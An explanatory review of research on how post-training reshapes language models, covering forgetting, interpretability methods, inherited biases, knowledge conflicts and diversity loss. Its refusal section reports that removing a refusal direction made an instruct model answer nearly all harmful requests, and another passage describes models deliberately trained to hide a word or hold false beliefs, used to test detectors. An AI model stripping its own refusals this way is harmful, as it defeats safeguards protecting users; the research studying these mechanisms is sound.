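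Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, using reinforcement learning and SFT separately. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely moved with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. Reinforcement learning's sparser updates don't seem to explain the difference, because KL divergence predicted forgetting more consistently than the size, sparsity or rank of an update did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. How much a model forgets seems to depend on how far the training answers are from what it would have written anyway.

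### Four ways to study internal states

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes an internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, for every token. Researchers mainly use four methods to study these states, and each can miss something.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the internal state, such as whether a statement is true. An accurate probe shows that the internal state contains the information, but the model may never use it. Adding a steering vector to the internal state, as Venhoff and colleagues did, tests whether changing that state changes the model's behaviour. However, a large steering vector can produce a behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

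Activation patching copies internal states from one run, or one model, into another to see whether the output changes accordingly. It can locate a difference at a given layer, but it doesn't show which earlier calculation produced it. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It describes both with a single list of features, which shows which features matter to only one model, but it tends to miss rare features.

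### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their SFT and instruct versions. To find where a model draws on a fact, they first gave it a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one internal state at a time with the matching state from a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France". If the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true", that state carried some of the relevant knowledge.

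For Llama, the maps of these places before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher for every set of facts. The maps left out weaker effects, so small changes may not show up in them. Copying states from the base model into a tuned one nearly always worked, but copying them the other way often failed. The tuned models could therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but they had also developed some that the base model couldn't use.

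The researchers then subtracted the average internal state for false statements from the average for true ones to get a "truthfulness direction". A probe built from the base model's direction classified the instruct model's states about as well as one built from the instruct model's own direction, with differences of less than 4 percentage points on six datasets. Steering with the base model's direction also flipped the instruct model's answers about as effectively as steering with the instruct model's own.

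Refusal gave a very different result. Du, Li and colleagues found a refusal direction in each version of Llama by comparing harmful with harmless requests. They then added it to the instruct model's internal states to cause refusals, or removed it to prevent them:

| Source of the direction | Harmless requests refused after adding it | Harmful requests refused after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 98% |
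| Instruct model | 100% | 1% |
| SFT model | 98% | 36% |
| Base model | 8% | 95% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the instruct model. But it made the SFT version refuse 85% of harmless requests, and the base model already refused 21% of harmful ones, so post-training didn't create refusal from nothing. Post-training greatly changed what triggers a refusal inside the model but left its representation of truth mostly unchanged.

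Post-training also changes how confident a model is in its predictions. Du, Li and colleagues suspected that this change came from "entropy neurons", units in the last layer that make a prediction more or less certain without changing which token comes first. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

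### Template tokens and a reused direction

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to look for features that chat tuning had added to Google's Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most of these labels were unreliable. The usual training method penalises each model's use of a feature, which can make an existing concept look new. It can drop a feature from the base model's description when the feature is weaker there, or describe one shared concept with different features in the two models.

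A crosscoder with a different training rule largely avoided both errors. It found chat-specific features for false information, personal questions to the model and various reasons to refuse, among others. Much of what chat tuning had added was concentrated at the template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Their position lets the model use them to combine information from the preceding text and prepare a reply. This may be one reason leaving out the template can change a tuned model's behaviour so much.

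Even the improved crosscoder can miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, because it can use only a limited number of features at a time and common content takes up most of them. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) therefore also trained their crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models. They tested it on ten models that researchers had deliberately altered, for instance by teaching them a false belief or training them to conceal a word. Unlike earlier crosscoders, it found features that strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour. If an ordinary crosscoder finds nothing new in a tuned model, that is only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

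Some apparently new behaviour relies on representations that the base model already had. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another. The researchers ran the base model Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning traces from a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and recorded the base model's internal states about 8 to 13 tokens before each change of approach. They then computed a steering vector as the difference between these states and the average.

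Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it write "Wait" and "Hmm" much more often, but adding the vector to the base model did not. A vector taken from the distilled model pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction). The base model's vector didn't directly raise the probability of the word "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that the distilled model had learned to backtrack in response to.

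The direction is only part of the mechanism. It was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. The study covers just one pair of models, and it doesn't prove that base models can't backtrack. The steering experiments described earlier used trained vectors to bring out such reasoning steps in base models.

The idea that fine-tuning repurposes existing abilities predates today's reasoning models. In 2023, *How does fine-tuning affect your model?* reported that fine-tuning on artificial tasks rarely altered a model's underlying abilities. It usually added a small transformation on top of them, which the researchers called a "wrapper". Abilities that seemed lost could return within a few steps of further training. The researchers warned that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model on an unrelated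 task.

### Representation and readout

Even if a model represents the right information, its answer may not reflect it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) separates what a model represents from its readout, which is how it turns that information into an answer. The study compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion weights with their post-trained versions. The models are two sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B.

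The models had to judge whether a German text was by a human or an AI. The texts were students' chat messages, segments of local newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. For every text, Laubrock measured how much more probable the model made the answer "AI" than the answer "human". He summed up the results with a measure from psychology called d′ ("d-prime"):

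d′ = √2 × z(A)

Here A is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts that chance into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives an A of 50% and a d′ of 0. A d′ of 1 means an A of about 76%, and a negative d′ means the model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Because d′ depends only on the ranking, a model that calls every text human can still have a high d′.

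Probes separated the texts easily, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well, so the separation came mostly from ordinary differences in vocabulary and style.

The models made little use of these clues in their own answers, and post-training made the answers worse. With the same prompt for both versions, d′ fell by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model that starts at chance, such a fall would lower A from 50% to about 40%. d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. Gemma 3 12B dropped from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries, while OLMo 2 improved from −0.07 to 0.28 on the chat messages. Across three versions of the prompt, the average fall was 0.29, although individual results varied a good deal with the wording. The decline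 was in how the models ranked the texts. A user would often have noticed no change, because in most cases the model gave nearly every text the same one-word answer.

Post-training had the opposite effect on judgments of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The highest measurable d′ in this test was 4.54:

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
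|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

A probe could distinguish true statements from false ones perfectly in all six base models, but four of them gave poor answers. The Gemma figures are less certain because those base models put most of their probability on words other than "True" and "False". The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 may have been responding to whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". When Laubrock trained a probe on their states for simple statements and applied it to negated ones, it ranked false statements above true ones. After SFT, it ranked them correctly.

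Post-training changed the answers much less on a set of varied facts without negation. The base models' answers to these were mostly already close to what the probes could detect, so a better readout had less unused information to draw on.

Laubrock traced the decline in the authorship judgments using OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers had released a checkpoint after each training stage. On the textbook summaries, the decline appeared during SFT. He built hybrids with the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, d′ was 0.59, at least as good as the base model's 0.43. When the first 8 came from the SFT model and the rest from the base model, d′ was −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 layers of the SFT model were enough to cause the full decline.

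The weights responsible for the decline therefore seem to be in the early layers, although the evidence is not conclusive. The second Apertus hybrid did much worse than the SFT model's −0.04, so joining the layers must itself have had some effect. On the chat messages, the early SFT layers alone did not reproduce the change. For negated statements, the important weights were in the middle layers.

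From the middle of the network onwards, using activation patching to swap the two checkpoints' internal states at the text's tokens did not affect the authorship judgments. Swapping the states at the question and answer cue after the text transferred most or all of the change in those judgments. The prompts contained no template tokens, so the change that Minder and colleagues found at such tokens may be part of a broader change in how models process whatever comes between a text and their answer.

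These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis for representation. Probes trained on a base model's states for the text worked almost as well on the post-trained model, so post-training had left most of the information they used in place. One exception was OLMo 2, where the states for the negated statement itself accounted for up to 82% of the improvement at one layer, so SFT had changed how the model represented the statement.

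After post-training, some of a model's one-word judgments became much more accurate and others became less accurate. For answers, this contradicts the hypothesis that post-training changes only format and style. The change also depended on weights in the early and middle layers, which does not fit the view of post-training as a wrapper on top of the network.

Post-training also changed how the models used information in the prompt. Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. For an ideal judge, this should shift the log-odds of "AI" by

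ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 2.77

for every text. The base models shifted by only 6% to 51% of this amount, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as they should. Part of the increase arose because post-trained models give more extreme probabilities in general.

The effect of post-training on a model's ability to make a judgment may depend on whether the data includes relevant examples. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a text was written by an AI. To test whether such examples matter, he fine-tuned the base model on 20,000 of the original SFT conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news articles.

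Adding the judgments raised d′ from −0.30 to 4.28 on new articles from the same source, from −0.06 to 2.18 on the local newspaper segments, and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the textbook summaries. On the chat messages, d′ fell from 0.04 to −0.58, because some of the features that mark AI writing in news are more typical of humans in chat. Probes still found the correct information about the chat messages, so the model had learned a readout that worked for news but not for chat. Training on the conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline that followed OLMo 2's official SFT, so it is still unclear which part of the real training data caused it.

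## Facts, expectations and biases carried over from pretraining

A model learns skills from its pretraining text, and also expectations, such as which sentences are likely, which version of a puzzle is usual and who directed which film. These expectations still influence its answers after post-training, sometimes against the user's instructions. Researchers have measured this influence by swapping training data between models, altering familiar tasks and contradicting facts a model has learned.

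### Swapping instruction data between base models

People tend to prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", and language models often show similar cognitive biases. Two assistants may differ in their biases because of their base models or because of their fine-tuning data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated these causes in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping the fine-tuning data between models.

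They fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both its own instruction dataset and the other's. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant, while T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, producing 12 models.

The researchers tested 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one designed to trigger the bias. In a test of anchoring, the neutral prompt asked what level of funding the model would allocate. The other first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The 32 scores together describe a model's pattern of biases, and the distance between two patterns shows how much two models differ:

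| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction dataset | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

For each model, the silhouette score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

where a is its average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the other group. The table gives the average over all models. A score of 1 would mean perfectly separate groups, and 0 means no separation. Of the groupings in the table, only the one by base model was statistically significant. When the researchers compared answers scenario by scenario, the dataset also had a significant effect, but the base model still had a larger one (0.066 against 0.034).

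A tuned model's biases depend more on its base model than on its tuning dataset, but the groups of models sharing a base model or a dataset overlap heavily. Models with different base models were only about 12% further apart than models with the same one, and the difference for datasets was about 4%. Chance also affects the biases. For some biases, one random seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher one, so a single tuned model is a poor guide to the biases of its base model.

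OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining data, so the experiment can't show that the data caused the difference. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are much more alike.

Fine-tuning still greatly changed the strength of some biases. One test measured how much a conclusion's believability affects whether a model judges an argument valid. OLMo's score moved from 0.04 before fine-tuning to −0.32 after it, and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. After the swap, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. The base model seems to have determined the direction of this bias, although the bias hardly showed before fine-tuning.

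### Likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a sentence encoded with a shift of 13, which it correctly decoded as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When they encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

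Both shifts require the same procedure, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in online text. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that people use it on internet forums to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. The likelihood of the input usually had less effect.

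This is to be expected of a system that combines uncertain evidence with expectations about text. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given a prompt is proportional to

(how well the answer fits the prompt) × (how likely the answer is as text)

Suppose a model decodes a cipher imperfectly, so that the correct answer fits the letters only 100 times better than some common sentence. If the common sentence is 1,000 times more likely as text, the model will favour it by 10 to 1. With better decoding, the correct answer might fit 100,000 times better, and the model would then favour the correct answer by 100 to 1. The model's expectations about which text is likely also help when a prompt contains a typing error, because the likely reading is usually right.

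*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. But it did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. On the standard tests, it scored about the same on rare and common versions.

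The gap returned when the tasks became harder. For example, o1-preview was better at sorting words alphabetically than in reverse order when all the words began with "i". It scored 100% on ordinary acronyms and 99.9% on the rarer task of forming acronyms from second letters, but used far more reasoning tokens on the latter. Longer reasoning seems to partly make up for a task being unfamiliar.

These studies did not compare a base model with its tuned version. Their evidence for a link to pretraining is that models are more accurate on more common tasks and sentences, and o1-preview may differ from GPT-4 in more than its reasoning training. Newer models may solve such ciphers almost perfectly, but this wouldn't prove that the expectations had gone, because they could still matter on harder problems. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes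 a test that can detect these expectations even in models that solve the ciphers well. The model must identify the shift used on a random string of letters, for which all 26 shifts are equally plausible, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

A well-known riddle describes a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the day he leaves to Monday, so the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday. They made 30 such pairs and tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

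The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones, mostly because they answered as if the original trick were still there. Human participants answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. Given the first 40% of each original riddle, some models could continue many of them almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version.

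Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct on 91% of all the riddles and lost the least accuracy on the altered ones, so the error is not inevitable. All the models answered without a reasoning mode. Reasoning might have helped them detect the change, but it doesn't always do so. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives examples of reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, falling back on the usual solution to an altered puzzle. In one case, the prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs, and the model treated that statement as a typo.

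Reasoning can also turn a correct answer to a simple factual question into a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with and without thinking on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, and found that some answers changed from right to wrong with thinking. The weights were the same in both modes, so the models had not lost these facts. Overall, reasoning training seems to have reduced models' weakness on rare tasks more clearly than their bias towards likely answers or familiar solutions.

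### Stored facts and facts in the prompt

Users often give a model a document that contradicts something it learned in pretraining. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this on five chat models with 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. A false statement placed before the question usually changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

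The models resisted more if they had already answered the question. When a second message then introduced the false statement as a new source, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models were more likely to keep their answer on questions about well-known subjects. Llama 4 Maverick gave up its answer on 84.6% of questions about the least-viewed third of Wikipedia subjects and 53.8% of those about the most-viewed third. Facts that appear often in pretraining text are presumably harder to override.

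These figures don't measure whether a model has been persuaded, because a user who puts a statement before a question may want an answer based on it, and the prompt didn't say which source to trust. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, the share of answers that followed the statement fell from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

Even clear instructions don't fully stop a model from mixing its own knowledge with the text it is given. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions with a passage and told it to rely only on its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible false claim, and 33.7% when the passage plausibly supported a different answer. When told to use only the passage instead, it scored about 31 points lower with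 implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its knowledge. Conflicts between the passage and a model's knowledge had little effect when the model only had to copy a sentence.

Sun and colleagues also found that asking models for a rationale made them rely more on the passage. This helps when the answer should come from the passage and hurts when it should come from the model's own knowledge. The finding suggests that writing out reasoning doesn't always protect a model from a misleading document, but neither study compared models before and after reasoning training.

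Fine-tuning can make a model rely either more or less on the documents it is given, relative to what it learned in pretraining. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions in fields such as law and health. Each question came after eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the same field as the question. Models trained with more documents from the question's field did better on new questions that came with helpful documents, but worse when the documents were misleading or missing.

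Their explanation is that a model needs to store less information in its weights if it can reduce its training error by reading the prompt. But according to earlier work cited in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), fine-tuning on many examples whose answers a model already knows makes it rely more on stored facts, even if the prompt contradicts them. In both cases, the model comes to rely on whichever source, the prompt or its weights, was more useful in training.

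Uzunoglu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in pretraining. They trained small models on the same 10 billion tokens from books, but varied how much text the models could see at once, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on questions asked without supporting text peaked at about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

### Teaching a model new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that models learn new facts more slowly than they learn examples that match what they already know. Once they learn the new facts, they become more likely to make up answers to other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that this tendency grows with the share of new facts in the training data.

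Later studies suggest two reasons. When a tuned model lacks the information to answer a question, it imitates the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its training. If those answers were all confident and specific, it learns to answer confidently and specifically even without the information. Training on a new fact can also change the model's answers in unrelated contexts. For instance, training a model on the fact that a certain scientist lives in Oslo might make it more likely to answer "Oslo" to questions about a different scientist.

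One way to limit the damage is to fine-tune only on facts the model probably knows. *Gradual Learning* (2024) reports that Gekhman and colleagues got higher test accuracy and less overfitting this way than by training on all the facts. But this doesn't help a developer who wants to teach the model about a new product or a recent event.

The format of the training data may be part of the problem. A question-and-answer pair presents a fact in one form, whereas pretraining text may repeat it in news reports, encyclopedia entries and conversations. Developers can imitate this variety by having a model write many synthetic documents that mention the new fact in different ways, and then training on them with the next-token objective. If the documents are varied enough, memorising a single sentence does little to help predict the rest, and the model is more likely to link the fact to related ones.

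Fine-tuning can add facts that a model can use, such as the recent news events in the experiment described earlier. It can also implant falsehoods, and researchers did this deliberately in some of the models they used to test crosscoders. Neither result shows that the new information is as reliable, or as well connected to other knowledge, as a fact from pretraining.

### Forgetting by question and type of training

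Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some facts while it improves on other questions. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares nearly 30 pairs of models question by question, before and after a stage of training. It counts a question as forgotten if the answer went from right to wrong.

Multiple-choice questions need a correction, because a model may have guessed correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. With accuracy A before training, accuracy B after it and k options per question, adjusted forgetting is

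(share of answers that went from right to wrong) − (1 − A) × (1 − B) / (k − 1)

Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions before training. After training, 14% of its answers have gone from right to wrong and another 14% from wrong to right, so its score is still 60%. Luck would account for about 5 points of the right-to-wrong changes (0.4 × 0.4 / 3), which leaves about 9 points.

In the results below, "low" forgetting means less than 10% of questions, "moderate" 10% to 20%, and "high" more than 20%:

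| Type of training | Forgetting | Improvement on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or maths | Low to moderate in all categories | Small |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and general knowledge | Substantial in maths |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Mostly low, but moderate in general knowledge and high in culture | Large in maths and logic |
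| Reasoning training from an instruct model, with little data | Low | Small, except on maths problems with free-form answers |
| Reasoning training from an instruct model, with much data | Varied, and high after narrow training on code | Varied |

Larger models usually forgot less. The models may have lost cultural and general knowledge because training on maths and logic gives a model little practice at recalling such facts. The comparison can't confirm this, since the published models differ in many ways.

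In a survey of published models, Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But in a controlled experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. The experiment is better evidence about the methods themselves because it used the same starting model and tasks for both, while the survey is a better guide to how much forgetting occurs in practice.

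### Lost facts and facts that are harder to elicit

A wrong answer after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the fact is gone from the weights. Harmon and colleagues tested models that had been further pretrained on code. When tested with a chat template and no examples, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, but most of this forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples. The models had often put the right answer inside a piece of code, where the scoring program couldn't find it. Some reasoning models trained on code gave a number from the list of options instead of its letter.

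The researchers reduced such errors by having another language model extract the answers. They warn that their measure can count a fact as forgotten when it is only harder to elicit. It can also count a fact as learned when it is only easier to elicit, and they attribute much of the improvement to better instruction following after training.

Several tests can help show whether a fine-tuned model has lost a fact or just fails to state it. If a different prompt or a few more attempts bring back the correct answer, and the answer is too specific to be a lucky guess, the model still has the fact. If the model relearns the fact from far fewer examples than it needs for a comparable new one, some trace of it probably remained. Probes can also find knowledge that the model's answers omit. When all these tests fail, the fact is lost for practical purposes, though a better method might still recover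 it.

Base models can have hidden knowledge too. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of two models and tested them on 18 datasets. Some of the benefits of further pretraining appeared only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made the models more sensitive to the wording of prompts, but further pretraining reduced this sensitivity. A test with a single prompt can therefore underestimate what a model knows, both before and after fine-tuning.

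### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Longer pretraining generally improves a base model, but it can make the fine-tuned version worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on the same instruction data. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. Its results were no better than those of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

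To find out why, the researchers trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. Both the noise and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Extra pretraining can therefore improve a model but leave it worse after fine-tuning. For example, if extra pretraining raises a score by 1 point but increases the damage from fine-tuning from 1 point to 3, the final score is 1 point lower. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning reduces the damage, but can also limit how much the model learns.

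Springer and colleagues did not find this decline in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, whereas the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. The study doesn't establish that the decline depends on this ratio. If it does, a model with 7 billion weights would need about 17 trillion tokens to show the same decline.

It is also uncertain why models forget more in fine-tuning the longer they were pretrained. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) confirms the effect, and its researchers suspected that lowering the learning rate late in pretraining makes models more sensitive to changes in their weights. When they tested this directly on SmolLM3, sensitivity developed in much the same way whether or not they lowered the rate, but they thought the 2,000-step run was probably too short to settle the question.

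Developers may be able to avoid some of the problem by changing how they pretrain models. In experiments with 60-million-weight models, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that a higher peak learning rate made the models less sensitive to fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tested weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, by pretraining nine models with different settings and fine-tuning each on six reasoning datasets. Stronger weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning at every learning rate tested, and the best model before fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards.

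## Diversity, calibration and resemblance to human answers

Many requests have more than one acceptable answer. For these, how a model spreads probability across the answers matters as well as which answer is most likely. Post-training usually narrows that spread. The model's stories become more alike, it imitates groups of people less well, and its confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right.

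### How rewards narrow a distribution

With the base model as the reference and β as the strength of the KL penalty, RLHF maximises

expected reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ base model)

Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives the best possible solution, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows:

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

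This is known as exponential tilting. Suppose a base model has three possible answers to a request for a metaphor about time. It compares time to a river, compares it to a thief, or writes something confused. The reward model slightly prefers the river to the thief:

| Answer | Reward | Base model | Tuned, β = 0.5 | Tuned, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 1.0 | 50% | 68.7% | 92.5% |
| Thief | 0.8 | 30% | 27.6% | 7.5% |
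| Confused | 0 | 20% | 3.7% | under 0.01% |

With the stronger penalty, training mostly removes the confused answer. With the weaker one, it also removes most of the thieves answers, because a reward difference of 0.2 multiplies the ratio of river answers to thieves answers by e², or about 7.4. If the two good answers had equal rewards, they would keep their original ratio of 5 to 3 for any β.

Equal rewards may be rare, because people tend to prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) models this by adding α × ln(base probability) to the reward, which raises the base probability in the formula to the power 1 + α/β. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 5, and the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good answers grows from 5:3 to about 13:1. This sharpens the base model's distribution in the same way as power sampling.

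*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to rate the answer with the higher probability under a base model as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. Some of this preference may be justified, since the more typical of two correct answers may also be clearer.

According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure towards a single answer comes from maximising reward, and the KL penalty only opposes it. But the formula describes the result of perfect training, and real training can stop far short of that. Olmo 3's developers used no KL penalty in reinforcement learning, yet the versions they trained directly from the base model kept most of its diversity.

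### Where Olmo 3 loses diversity

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures diversity across 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Diversity is the average distance between these lists, here as a percentage of the base model's:

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
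|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning version lost most of its diversity while learning to imitate traces from just two other models. The instruct version's supervised fine-tuning started from that checkpoint but used examples from more sources, and it recovered some of the lost diversity. The training data therefore seems to matter as much as the method, although their effects are hard to separate because the two versions share part of their training.

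In story writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both the reasoning and instruct versions. Their wording became more varied even as their content converged. A language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all the diversity but won only about half of these comparisons. Most users who want a single story would probably accept the lower diversity of the reasoning and instruct versions, but someone who wants 16 different plots might not.

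Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, less than 10% of the loss remained on the programming benchmark HumanEval, compared with 57% to 64% in maths and 83% on a test of following instructions. Losing diversity has a drawback even when the answers are correct, because a majority vote helps only if a model's attempts differ. Voting among 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points and the reasoning version's by 0.4, though the reasoning version was already right 93% of the time.

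### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. On an embedding scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

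As a baseline for these numbers, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often. The answers therefore do converge, but much less than the original baseline suggests.

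Nobody has established how varied people's answers to the same prompts would be. In a new test by Schaeffer and colleagues, 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models compared it to a river, but this is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. They tried to collect human answers for comparison but did not use the submissions because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

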